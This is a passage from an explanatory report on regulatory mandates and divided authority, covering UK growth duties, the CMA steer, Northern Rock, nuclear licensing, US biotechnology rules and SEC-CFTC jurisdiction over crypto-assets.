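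When Ofcom's general duties conflict with its duty to secure a universal postal service, which delivers to every address at a uniform price, Parliament requires it to put the postal duty first. But that priority does not determine how good the service must be. In July 2025 Ofcom allowed a slower service so that Royal Mail could afford to keep providing it. Ofcom let the company deliver second-class letters only every other weekday and cut its target for delivering first-class letters the next day from 93% to 90%. It estimated that the new delivery pattern could save Royal Mail £250 million to £425 million a year.

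### A single duty and a new chair

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has one statutory duty, to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. Marcus Bokkerink, then its chair, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee in 2023 that this single duty gave it "consistency of purpose and consistency of application". The CMA's powers were growing at the time, and from January 2025 it could set rules of conduct for the largest technology companies.

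In December 2024 the prime minister, the chancellor and the business secretary wrote to 17 regulators, including the CMA, telling them to prioritise growth and asking each to propose five reforms. In January 2025 the government replaced Bokkerink, the CMA's chair, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said Bokkerink had made way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction. Critics objected to choosing a former executive of a company the CMA had investigated.

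In May 2025 ministers issued a new policy statement, known as a "strategic steer", asking the CMA to support growth and investment, keep its interventions proportionate, and consider whether authorities abroad were already dealing with a problem. The CMA had already promised to cut the usual period of talks before a formal merger review from 65 working days to 40.

This is mandate drift without any amendment to the statute, and it closely resembles coalitional drift because it followed a change of government. It is less clear how far the new chair caused it. In December 2024, while Bokkerink was still chair, the CMA approved the merger of the mobile networks Vodafone and Three in return for promises to invest, whereas in earlier cases it had usually preferred to make companies sell parts of their business. Independent panels decide the CMA's in-depth merger cases, so a chair has more influence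 over the CMA's priorities than over any single merger decision.

Supporters of the steer can reply that competition helps growth, and that slow merger reviews harm businesses without helping consumers. Ministers also made their wishes clear by publishing them. Bokkerink's departure also weakens his own argument, because a single duty helps a regulator resist pressure only if its leaders can keep their jobs while they resist.

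The government is following the change in conduct with legislation. In May 2026 it announced a Competition Reform Bill intended partly to speed up competition investigations, according to MLex's *UK govt eyes competition, financial sector, regulatory reforms* (2026).

### The growth duty

Most of the other regulators that received the ministers' letter already had a legal duty concerning growth. The Deregulation Act 2015 created the Growth Duty, which took effect in 2017. It requires regulators to have regard to growth and to consider acting only when necessary and proportionately. The government extended the duty to Ofgem, Ofcom and Ofwat in May 2024, and it now covers 61 regulators. The two main financial regulators have a stronger version, a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness.

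The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) has the best evidence on how regulators responded to the Growth Duty. Of the 56 regulators that answered its survey, 71% reported specific actions. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, built an online tool that 6,000 businesses have used to write privacy notices. Ofgem said the duty contributed to its decision to speed up an additional £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission. This sum is different from the £28.1 billion in its 2025 decision. The Growth Duty may have made little difference to Ofgem's decision, because the net zero duty already gave it a strong reason to want those lines built.

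The auditors did not check whether the reported actions worked, and the business department could not say whether the duty had affected growth. The department had no definitive list of the regulators the duty covered. When it invited them to report in 2024, only 18 did.

In March 2025 the government published an Action Plan with 60 pledges from its key regulators, though about half were already in place or public. The government also promised to cut businesses' yearly administrative costs from regulation, which it put at £22.4 billion, by a quarter. This target covers only the cost of proving compliance, so it includes a landlord's bill for an energy certificate, for example, but not the insulation needed to earn a good rating. Businesses' total costs could therefore rise even if the government meets its target. By July 2026 the government had delivered net savings of about £1.5 billion a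 year, against a goal of £5.6 billion, according to its *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026).

Ministers now hold regular performance reviews with the main regulators and have agreed "Growth Goals" with them. Ofgem's goals include faster grid connections for data centres. The goals highlighted for Ofcom are about fibre broadband, mobile coverage and spectrum, where results are much easier to count than in online safety.

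The Regulating for Growth Bill, announced by the government in May 2026, would require regulators to actively support growth alongside their core responsibilities. It would also give ministers a statutory power to issue steers tailored to each sector, and make regulators report on what they had done. In September, HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) still described the Bill's powers to test new products under relaxed rules as coming the following year.

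Lord Willetts, who chairs the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that a stronger growth duty could give regulators more legal backing to focus on growth. The head of the medicines regulator did not expect it to change his agency's work much. A technology trade association feared that regulators would make the same decisions anyway and describe them as good for growth. Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, also doubts that the duty would change decisions by itself, and expects the Bill to make regulation more complicated. The steers may matter more than the duty, since the CMA changed course without a growth duty.

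### Should Parliament rank the goals?

The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee warned about accumulating duties before most of this happened. In a 2024 report on the country's 90 or so regulators, based on evidence from 15 witnesses and 91 public written submissions, it concluded that governments and Parliament had given some regulators too many duties without a clear order of priority. It asked ministers to remove some duties and rank the rest. Charles Randell, a former chair of the Financial Conduct Authority, gave a democratic reason for doing so, saying that regulators lacked the legitimacy to decide questions such as which consumers should go without a service.

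The government's response was inconsistent. In November 2023, during the inquiry, it announced a review to simplify the economic regulators' duties but also confirmed that it would extend the Growth Duty to three of them. The business department did not send a minister to give evidence.

The main contrary evidence came from Gareth Davies, who considered balancing competing objectives a regulator's ordinary work. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, added that a regulator finds it harder to respond to change if legislation fixes its whole approach. The gas and postal decisions support both views. A ranking of objectives could not have settled how Ofgem should divide the cost of a pipe between today's customers and those of 2045, or how many first-class letters Ofcom should allow to arrive late.

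But the National Audit Office, which Davies heads, has since criticised the government for giving regulators too little help with these trade-offs. In its example, looser mortgage lending rules let more people buy homes, but more of them will later lose those homes. Ministers want regulators to take more risks of this kind, yet the Treasury and the business department had not asked other departments to state how much risk they would accept. In June 2026 the Public Accounts Committee's *Merging of regulators should be considered as businesses struggle with complexity* reported that the Treasury did not know which risks it expected regulators to take.

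One explanation is that politicians want to avoid blame. Dan Corry, who reviewed environmental regulation for the government, told the Lords committee in its later inquiry that politicians would rather leave difficult trade-offs to the regulator.

The government's plan for Ofgem moves further away from ranking the regulator's duties. The government's April 2026 review recommended replacing Ofgem's single principal objective with three equal duties: consumer protection, net zero and economic growth. According to Argus Media's *UK gives energy regulator growth and net zero mandates* (2026), this would let Ofgem give more weight to long-term investment in networks. The new list of duties would be shorter and easier to understand than the present one. But a household that thought its bill too high could no longer argue that consumers come first, and Ofgem could defend almost any division of the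 cost by citing one of the three duties.

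## When does dividing authority protect the public, and when does it leave gaps?

A second regulator can notice a danger that the first has missed, although critics of water regulation in England treated duplicated work, such as the companies' repeated reports on storm overflows, mainly as waste. Whether the second regulator notices the danger depends largely on where the two get their information and how hard each works when they share the job.

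### Two chances to catch a hazard

The political scientist Martin Landau used an argument from engineering to defend duplication in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. A car has two brake circuits because either may fail, but both are unlikely to fail at once. Landau thought governments should expect agencies to fail too, and should not abolish one merely because another does similar work.

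Suppose the imaginary Drone Authority catches 80% of dangerous drones and misses 20%. If the aviation regulator also checks every drone and misses 20%, the two together miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. Doubling the inspections cuts missed hazards by four-fifths. Freeman and Rossi give a similar example from offshore drilling, in which a Coast Guard inspector on a rig finds a fault the drilling regulator had overlooked.

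The 4% figure is correct only if the regulators' mistakes are unrelated, and often they aren't, because both regulators get their facts from the company. Suppose both rely on operators' test reports, and the reports omit one hazard in ten, which neither regulator can then catch. To catch 80% of all hazards, each regulator must catch about 89% of those in the reports. Together they miss very few of the reported hazards but about 11% of all hazards, nearly three times the 4% figure. A third regulator reading the same reports would reduce that only to about 10%. Having an inspector buy some drones and test them would help much more.

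Aviation authorities around the world could have checked the Boeing 737 MAX themselves, but they largely accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification, so they had little chance of catching what the agency had missed.

Regulators with different missions are less likely to share blind spots. The legal scholars Farber and O'Connell argue that some conflicts between agencies prevent groupthink and can make decisions seem more legitimate to the people affected (summarised in Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing*, 2018). Splitting authority may also make capture harder, since an industry has to win over two regulators. That protection disappears if either regulator can block the other, because the industry then needs to capture only one.

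### When regulators rely on each other

A second regulator may also lead the first to relax. If the aviation regulator already catches 80% of dangerous drones, the Authority's inspections change the outcome for only one dangerous drone in five. The Authority's chair may reasonably move inspectors to other work, and the head of the aviation regulator may reason likewise. If each relaxes until it catches only 50%, together they miss 25%, more than the 20% the aviation regulator first missed by itself.

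| Who checks the drones | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| One regulator that catches 80% | 20% |
| Two independent regulators that each catch 80% | 4% |
| Two that each catch 80% but share incomplete reports | 11% |
| Two independent regulators that each relax to 50% | 25% |

Two independent regulators catch more hazards than the original one only if each still catches more than about 55% of them. Officials may not notice when their agency falls below that level, because they can point to the other agency as a safeguard.

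In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) models agencies that choose how much effort to make and may want different policies from the politicians who created them. Giving several agencies the same job can help politicians when the agencies don't share their aims. It helps less if even one agency has similar aims, and several agencies may achieve less than one if each leaves the work to the others. Politicians may also not need a second agency if they can credibly threaten to take the job away from the first. So the case for overlap is strongest when politicians distrust all the available agencies and would find it hard to replace any of them.

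Foarta (2022) argues in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability* that overlapping agencies of unequal ability can also help voters hold politicians to account. Legislators may see less benefit in being held to account. Freeman and Rossi point out that members of Congress can take credit for what their favoured agency does well and blame the others when something goes wrong.

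### Too many vetoes

If a project needs approval from several regulators, each added regulator makes a mistaken refusal more likely. Suppose the operator's new depot is safe, but each of three regulators has an independent 10% chance of refusing it by mistake. The chance that all three approve is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With six regulators it falls to 53%. More approvals can also mean more delay, since three six-month reviews take six months if they run at the same time but eighteen if each regulator waits for the previous one to finish.

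Economists call this an anticommons, where a resource goes to waste because too many people can keep others out. It is the reverse of a commons, such as a shared pasture, which people exhaust because too many of them may use it. The law professor Michael Heller used the idea to explain why Moscow buildings stood empty in the 1990s while kiosks filled the streets outside. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several agencies.

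Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, turned Heller's idea into a mathematical model. They imagined a car park where one person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and every driver needs both. Suppose 120 drivers would park if parking were free, and each £1 added to the total price deters ten of them. A single owner would charge £6, attract 60 cars and earn £360.

With two sellers, each chooses the price that earns it the most, given what the other charges. If the red permit costs £4, the green seller does best by also charging £4, and vice versa. Drivers now pay £8 in total, and only 40 park. When the green seller raises its price, the red seller loses customers too, but the green seller has no reason to take that into account.

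| Permits needed | Price of each | Total price | Cars | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £6 | £6 | 60 | £360 |
| 2 | £4 | £8 | 40 | £320 |
| 3 | £3 | £9 | 30 | £270 |
| 5 | £2 | £10 | 20 | £200 |

With *n* permit sellers, the number of cars is 120/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero as the number of sellers grows. The sellers also earn less than if they had acted as one.

Regulators can be compared to permit sellers if the "price" means the conditions each regulator imposes. An environmental official who asks for another year of surveys protects wildlife but does not bear the harm to the other regulators' goals. Regulators do differ from permit sellers, as Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge. Officials seldom keep the fees, and the law may let them refuse only for good reason. Bargaining may also be harder among officials than among businesses, because a seller can accept money to lower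 a price, but money would not sway an official who believes in a cause.

The model also leaves out projects that ought to fail. Buchanan and Yoon grant that environmental authorities have stopped some harmful developments along with useful ones. Xiong, Wang and colleagues measured the cost to firms more directly in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, a study of partnerships between government and private contractors in China. They found contractors' compliance costs rose with duplication among agencies, though not linearly.

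### How overlaps and gaps arise

Split authority is normal in American government. The average law delegates to almost three executive agencies, according to research by Farhang and Yaver cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Scholars disagree about how much of this division legislators intend.

In a 2006 article, Gersen treated overlapping jurisdiction and gaps in jurisdiction, which he called "underlapping," as tools a legislature may choose to use. Overlap can make agencies compete to do the job well. Congress deliberately created a gap when it barred most federal passenger-safety rules for private spacecraft.

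Sharing authority can also help politicians reach a compromise. Suppose the aviation regulator would let drones fly 30 metres from houses and the environmental agency would insist on 70, while the president wants 40 and the legislature 60. The president and the legislature may not agree to give either agency full control, but both may accept a joint decision that is likely to end near 50. Freeman and Rossi use a more general version of this argument, which they take from McNollgast. They add that the agencies may not settle on an outcome the politicians like.

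Marisam (2011) argues in *Duplicative Delegations* that most duplication is unintended or a by-product of other aims. Statutes are full of provisions that two agencies could each reasonably read as giving them the same power. If every agency acted on all of these provisions, it would seriously disrupt the system, but Congress and the White House have developed ways to screen out duplication after statutes are enacted. Marisam argues that this usually takes fewer resources than writing perfect boundaries into every statute, and that some duplication isn't worth removing.

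Agencies with overlapping authority may avoid duplication by doing nothing. Freeman and Rossi report Marisam's finding that abdication is the most common result when two agencies have the same power. A problem that both agencies could regulate may therefore go unregulated, and the statutes alone would not reveal this.

American financial regulation before 2008 had both overlaps and gaps. Five federal agencies each covered part of the industry, and several might regulate the same bank. Yet some nonbank financial companies escaped regulation, and no agency was responsible for risks to the whole system, a problem that a sixth agency covering only part of the industry would not have solved.

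Merging agencies does not necessarily remove the boundaries between them. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress combined all or part of 22 federal departments and agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi note that disputes over drug trafficking and immigration continued, and auditors warned that the confusion could put officers in danger. They think merging the financial regulators would similarly turn a problem between agencies into a problem within one.

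### Coordination and how it fails

Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against conflating overlap with coordination. Regulators with separate jurisdictions may need to work together closely, while regulators with the same jurisdiction may be more useful if they investigate independently. A legislature therefore has to decide how much regulators should coordinate as well as which powers each one gets. Freeman and Rossi describe several ways to arrange coordination.

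A duty to consult can be weak or strong. Under American pesticide law, the EPA "may consult" other agencies on an application, which it could probably have done anyway. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult wildlife officials before major projects. An agency that ignores their advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so the advice can work almost like a veto. The rules for hydropower dams fall in between. The energy regulator must adopt other agencies' recommendations unless these conflict with its legal duties, and it must publish its reasons for rejecting any. This design seems the best of the three because outsiders can see the disagreement, but one body still makes the decision.

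Regulators can also write a rule together. In 2009 carmakers faced three sets of standards: one from the highway safety agency in miles per gallon, one from the EPA in grams of greenhouse gas per mile, and one from California that 13 other states had adopted. At President Obama's urging, the two federal agencies wrote a joint rule. Their staff pooled data and compared computer models, and the highway safety agency used the EPA's research to improve its own models. California agreed to accept cars that met the federal standard, so manufacturers could build a single national fleet.

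Joint rules take a lot of staff time, and a powerful agency may dominate a weaker one. Joint rules are also rare, making up 139 of 3,572 federal rules (3.9%) in 2010. A president backed the car rule, but most coordination problems never get that much attention.

A memorandum of understanding, a written agreement between agencies about who does what, is much easier to produce. In a 1954 memorandum, the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would bring a case over a given prescription drug advertisement. But courts can seldom enforce such agreements, and agencies often leave them unpublished and may let them go out of date. By 2010, more than 15 federal agencies dealt with food safety and had 71 agreements among them, yet auditors had found inconsistent oversight and poor coordination in 2008.

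Appointing a lead agency can help, but not if the others are free to ignore it. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed a memorandum the next year that put the Department in the lead, yet applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies made a new agreement that gave the lead for projects on federal land to the departments that managed it, set timelines, and required one shared record of evidence. But a reluctant agency could still hold up the work by refusing to cooperate.

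All of these arrangements can also weaken the independence that makes a second regulator useful. Officials who work together every week may become less willing to criticise each other. Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that coordination required by statute may also blur who answers to the president for the result.

### Northern Rock

In 1997 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, divided responsibility for Britain's financial stability among three bodies. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks. The Bank of England watched over the financial system as a whole and could lend to a bank in trouble. The Treasury decided whether to risk public money. The three had a memorandum of understanding, and MPs on the Treasury Committee questioned them about it in February 2007.

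Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, relied heavily on money borrowed in financial markets, which froze in August 2007. News of emergency support from the Bank of England got out before the authorities were ready to announce it. On Friday 14 September savers began queuing to withdraw their money. Deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full but only 90% of the next £33,000, so a saver with £35,000 could lose £3,300 and had good reason to queue. Britain's first run on a bank since Victorian times ended only after the government guaranteed the deposits on Monday 17 September.

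The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) blamed Northern Rock's directors first, for a reckless business model. It also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty to supervise the bank. The FSA had already acknowledged "supervisory failings", according to *FSA replies to Treasury's allegations of failure*.

Much of the Treasury Committee's criticism was about the three bodies' joint actions. They had not prepared properly for the support operation, and they took days to complete and announce it when it should have taken hours. Their senior officials had no plan ready for the deposit guarantee. The system also lacked a clear leader and a strategy for communicating with the public. The chairman of the Public Accounts Committee later said that the Treasury's lack of preparation for a major bank failure had been evident since 2004 (The Independent, *MPs attack Treasury's Northern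 Rock failings over Rock*).

Northern Rock therefore had only one supervisor before the crisis, and nobody was assigned to catch what the FSA missed, which is the main weakness of a single regulator. During the crisis, Britain also faced the main weakness of shared authority, because the rescue needed three bodies to act together. A merger would have dealt with only part of this. The government had created the FSA by merging several financial supervisors, and the larger regulator still missed the danger.

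The Treasury Committee opposed dismantling the three-part system. It wanted a single authority under a new deputy governor of the Bank of England to handle failing banks. It did not want the FSA to have this role because it saw a need for "creative tension" between regulators. A supervisor that has approved of a bank for years may be slow to admit that the bank is failing.

The Banking Act 2009 put the Bank of England in charge of dealing with failing banks. In 2013 the government abolished the FSA, moved supervision of banks' soundness into the Bank of England's group, and gave consumer protection to the new Financial Conduct Authority. Legislation also required the Bank to warn the Treasury when public money might be at risk, and allowed the chancellor to direct the Bank in some crises. These reforms made it much clearer who was responsible for what in an emergency, though they did not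 reduce the number of organisations.

Coordination was still fragile. In a later report, the Treasury Committee asked why the Treasury no longer shared its consultation papers on reform with the other two bodies. The committee's chairman, John McFall, said the country could not afford "any ambiguity over who is in charge" (MPA, *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities*).

The new system was tested in March 2023, when the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble. The Bank of England consulted the other authorities and sold it to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and depositors lost nothing. This was an easier case than Northern Rock, because the bank was much smaller and had a willing buyer, but it was clear which authority had to act.

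### British nuclear licensing

A company that wants to build a nuclear power station in England needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), environmental permits from the Environment Agency, and planning consent from a minister, who takes advice from bodies such as Natural England. This division adds vetoes, but most of these bodies examine different risks, so there are few chances for one to catch a fault that another missed.

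In 2025 the government asked a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, chaired by John Fingleton, a former head of Britain's competition regulator, to review the system. Its final report that November concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations, and attributed this partly to fragmented and overly cautious regulation. Each body could add requirements for its own purposes, but none was responsible for keeping the total proportionate.

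The taskforce made 47 recommendations. The main one was to create a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would make unified decisions on behalf of the regulators and planning bodies. Until the commission was set up, a lead regulator would coordinate the others. The taskforce also wanted to merge the regulator of military nuclear safety into the ONR, because both oversaw some of the same sites. The government accepted the recommendations in principle at the November 2025 Budget and promised to carry them out within two years.

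Environmental groups objected most strongly to proposals to change the rules themselves, including one that would let developers meet some habitat requirements by paying into a fund. They also disputed the taskforce's best-known example, the Hinkley Point C power station. The taskforce put the cost of protecting fish there at about £700 million and thought this far out of proportion to the few protected fish it would save. Critics replied that the disputed underwater sound system accounted for only about £50 million of the total, and that the taskforce had undercounted the fish that would benefit.

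The taskforce was right that somebody should compare the total cost of a station's conditions with their total benefit. But a single decision-maker could also settle such conflicts out of public view, as the planned water regulator could. Split authority also causes only some of the expense. EDF, the French company building Hinkley Point C, says it made 7,000 design changes to satisfy British requirements. A commission applying the same standards would still demand any changes that came from strict standards rather than from disagreement between regulators.

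The ONR and the Environment Agency already had a less drastic way to coordinate. For years they had assessed new reactor designs together before a company chose a site. This let them find conflicts early, while the ONR still made its own judgement on safety and the Environment Agency on pollution. The joint assessments did not cover the later permits and planning decisions, where much of the trouble at Hinkley Point arose.

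### When a second regulator is worth having

The value of requiring another regulator's approval depends on how much worse it is to allow a dangerous product than to block a safe one. Suppose companies submit 100 drone designs, 90 safe and 10 dangerous. Each regulator approves 90% of the safe designs and 20% of the dangerous ones. All the regulators must approve a design before anyone can sell it, and their mistakes are independent.

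| Regulators who must approve | Safe designs approved | Dangerous designs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 2 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 65.6 | 0.08 |

Adding a second regulator stops an average of 1.6 additional dangerous designs and blocks 8.1 additional safe ones. That is worthwhile if a dangerous design does more than about five times as much harm as the loss of a safe one. A third regulator stops only another 0.32 dangerous designs and blocks another 7.3 safe ones, so a dangerous design would have to do about 23 times as much harm as the loss of a safe one. A legislature might accept a third regulator for reactors that could contaminate a city, but probably not for drones that might break a window.

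The case for a second regulator weakens further if both regulators depend on the same information. Before giving the second one a veto, legislators should ask whether it will run its own tests, hear from different witnesses or employ people with different expertise. If it will only reread the file the company gave the first regulator, the money would be better spent improving the file's contents.

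A second regulator can help protect the public without having a veto. The law can let it inspect, demand documents and publish a warning, while leaving the decision to one named body that must answer the warning within a fixed time. This gives a second chance to catch a hazard without adding another approval. It works less well when the deciding body is captured or afraid to act. In those cases, letting the second regulator halt the activity temporarily may be worth the delay.

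In an emergency, delay can be dangerous, as it was for Northern Rock. Several bodies can usefully watch for trouble, but the law should state in advance which of them acts and who can release the money. They should also rehearse together, because a memorandum they have never practised may fail on the first day of a crisis.

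## Who regulates a new product that existing laws did not foresee?

When no statute mentions a new product, a government can extend existing laws to cover it, let existing agencies dispute who has authority over it, or create a regulator for it. The United States extended its existing laws to cover biotechnology in 1986, and its financial agencies have disputed authority over crypto-assets for most of the past decade. Britain created a regulator for fertility treatment and embryo research in 1990.

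### Old laws for engineered organisms

By the early 1980s scientists could move genes between species, and companies wanted to grow engineered plants and microbes outdoors. No American statute dealt with genetic engineering. A White House statement of June 1986 predicted that biotechnology would become a major industrial force (Reagan Library, 1986). The administration relied on existing laws about pests, pesticides, food and drugs instead of waiting for new legislation.

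The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) based its policy on the idea that regulators should judge a product by its characteristics and use, whatever technique produced it. Each agency explained how its existing powers would apply. The workplace safety agency's contribution, OSHA's *Biotechnology* (1986), concluded that employers' general duty to keep workers safe already covered the field and that no new regulation was necessary.

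The White House had first proposed a science board with power to supervise and review the agencies' work. According to Hoffmann (1989), it settled for a committee that could only coordinate them. Another early critic, Fogelman, objected most to the assumption that outdoor experiments needed no detailed review if they used harmless organisms whose new genes came from the same genus.

Under the Framework, a developer must first work out which legal categories its product falls into. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Agriculture Department, regulates plant pests. Under its 1987 rules, an engineered plant usually needed a permit if the developer had used DNA from a pest. Many developers had, because a common way to insert genes uses a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. A developer who instead shot the same gene into the cells on metal particles could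 avoid review, even if the finished plants were almost identical.

The Environmental Protection Agency regulates pesticides, so if a corn plant makes its own insecticide, the agency regulates the insecticide and the genes that produce it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds developers responsible for the safety of food from engineered plants and, since 1992, has offered them voluntary consultations. It has stronger powers over engineered animals. The law defines a drug to include anything other than food that is meant to change the structure or function of an animal's body, and the FDA reads this to cover inserted DNA.

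| Product | Legal category | Main regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Weedkiller-resistant corn made with pest DNA | Possible plant pest, food | APHIS, FDA |
| Corn that makes its own insecticide | Possible plant pest, pesticide, food | APHIS, EPA, FDA |
| Gene-edited mushroom with no pest DNA | Food | FDA, by voluntary consultation |
| Fast-growing salmon | Animal drug, food | FDA |
| Mosquito designed to reduce mosquito numbers | Animal drug until 2017, then pesticide | FDA, then EPA |

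The categories leave agencies a lot of choice. In 2003 the FDA declined to regulate an aquarium fish engineered to glow, reasoning that nobody would eat it and that it seemed to pose no greater environmental threat than ordinary zebrafish. In December 2020 the Agriculture Department proposed taking over much of the regulation of engineered farm animals. The FDA's commissioner refused to sign an agreement on the transfer, which never took place.

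Thirty years after the Framework's publication, the Obama administration acknowledged in the White House's *Building on 30 Years of Experience* (2016) that the system could be challenging, "especially for small companies". It asked the three agencies to clarify who did what.

### A salmon as an animal drug

The AquAdvantage salmon is an Atlantic salmon with a growth hormone gene from a Chinook salmon. DNA from the ocean pout, an eel-like fish, keeps the gene switched on all year, so the salmon reaches market size in about half the usual time. Its developer, later named AquaBounty, opened a file with the FDA in 1995. Until 2009, the agency had not published guidance on how it would apply drug law to engineered animals.

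Under that law the company had to show that the inserted DNA was safe for the fish, that the fish was safe to eat, and that it grew as fast as the company claimed. Drug applications are normally confidential, which is less appropriate for an animal that could breed in a river than for a pill. The FDA held a public meeting on the salmon in 2010 and published a draft environmental assessment two years later. In November 2015 it approved the fish, on condition that AquaBounty produced sterile females in Canada and raised them in tanks on land in Panama.

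Congress then blocked sales until the government had settled how sellers should label the fish. The FDA lifted the resulting import ban in March 2019, after the Agriculture Department had written disclosure rules for engineered food. Fishing and environmental groups and the Quinault Indian Nation had meanwhile sued, arguing that Congress had never meant "drug" to include a fish's genes. A federal judge in California rejected that argument in December 2019. But in November 2020 he held that the FDA had not properly assessed what would happen if the salmon escaped and established themselves in the wild. He left the approval in place while the agency redid the assessment.

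AquaBounty sold its first American-grown salmon in 2021 and stopped farming fish in December 2024. Regulation was only part of its trouble. Many supermarkets had refused to stock the salmon, and the company was short of money. But drug law made the FDA responsible for a mainly ecological question on which fisheries and wildlife agencies had more expertise. The case settled an important point of law and let later developers of engineered animals see the regulatory route in advance, but one small company bore the burden of settling it.

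### A plant rule that lasted four years

APHIS announced in 2004 that it would reconsider its rules for engineered organisms. It published a proposal in 2008 and a final rule in May 2020, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts. The new rule exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could produce. Developers could sell these plants without prior review, although many asked APHIS to confirm the exemption. ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024) counts at least 99 exempt plants.

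The rule also left out APHIS's power over noxious weeds. The Plant Protection Act covers these weeds as well as pests, but APHIS kept its weed rules separate. Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions* explains that an engineered plant could count as a noxious weed only if its ordinary counterpart already did. The weed rules would therefore not have covered a harmless grass that engineering had made very hard to kill. Such a case was plausible, because an engineered lawn grass had spread from test fields in Oregon in 2003.

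Farming and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 the court found significant errors in both the exemptions and the treatment of weeds. It cancelled the rule for the future only. APHIS (2024) confirmed that earlier permits and decisions remained valid, so a plant's status could depend on whether its developer had asked before or after the ruling. The agency then returned to its old rules and "Am I Regulated" enquiry process, and in June 2025 it restored the text of those rules to the federal code.

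Work on a replacement has been slow. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that APHIS planned an interim rule called "Regaining Lost Efficiencies". In May, APHIS instead asked the public basic questions, reproduced by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, including whether engineered organisms carry a materially different pest risk from conventional ones and, if not, whether the rules should still distinguish between them. According to the National Law Review's *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (2026), the USDA also plans to exempt plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates. It had planned to propose the exemption in July but had published nothing by early August.

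Under the restored rules, APHIS deregulated an American chestnut on 28 August 2026 that was engineered to survive the blight that destroyed the species' forests, as Mondaq's *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered For Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (2026) reports. APHIS found it unlikely to be a greater plant pest risk than an ordinary chestnut. Pest risk is a narrow test for a tree that its developers want to spread through wild forests. APHIS now also argues that it need not assess environmental effects when deciding such petitions, citing a 2023 law that exempts decisions in which an agency has no discretion.

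### How two agencies could claim one token

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stocks, bonds and other investments. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives, including futures, which are contracts to trade something later at an agreed price. Congress created both agencies long before the invention of crypto-assets, which are digital tokens recorded on a shared ledger protected by cryptography.

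The SEC's claim depends on a 1946 Supreme Court case about a Florida citrus grove. The Howey company sold strips of the grove, mostly to people who lived elsewhere, and offered contracts under which it would tend the trees and share the profits. The Court held that the whole arrangement was an "investment contract", which the law treats as a security. Under the Howey test, an investment contract exists when someone invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects profits from the efforts of others.

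The CFTC's claim comes from the Commodity Exchange Act, which defines commodities to include grain, metal and almost anything else on which people trade futures. The same token can therefore meet the definitions of both a security and a commodity. Suppose a start-up sells tokens to pay for an online storage network it has promised to build. Buyers hope the start-up's work will raise the price, so the sale looks like an investment contract. Three years later, the network runs by itself and people spend the tokens on storage. Although its code has not changed, the token now looks more like a commodity.

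The SEC first applied the Howey test to tokens in a 2017 report on an organisation called The DAO, and then mostly in lawsuits. In March 2023 the CFTC sued the exchange Binance and described BUSD, a token designed to hold its value at one dollar, as a commodity. In June the SEC also sued Binance, alleging that it had sold BUSD as a security. A judge dismissed that part of the SEC's case a year later. Courts also disagreed with each other. In July 2023 one New York judge held that sales of the token XRP to institutions were investment contracts but sales on exchanges were not. Another judge in the same courthouse rejected that distinction within three weeks.

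There was also a gap in federal supervision alongside this overlap. The CFTC can punish fraud and manipulation in "spot" trading, where people buy a commodity outright, but it generally cannot license the trading platform. If a token was not a security, no federal market regulator supervised the exchange that sold it. When the FTX group collapsed in November 2022, a CFTC-licensed derivatives business it owned stayed solvent. That is some evidence for licensing, though FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas, where American rules might not have applied.

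### The SEC changes its mind

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, the SEC's acting chairman set up a task force on crypto-assets. Within months the agency had dropped its cases against Coinbase, the largest American exchange, and Binance. In January 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission made their work on crypto rules a joint project. They signed a memorandum of understanding in March, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Issues Interpretive Framework for Crypto Asset Classification* (2026), and released a shared interpretation of the law a week later.

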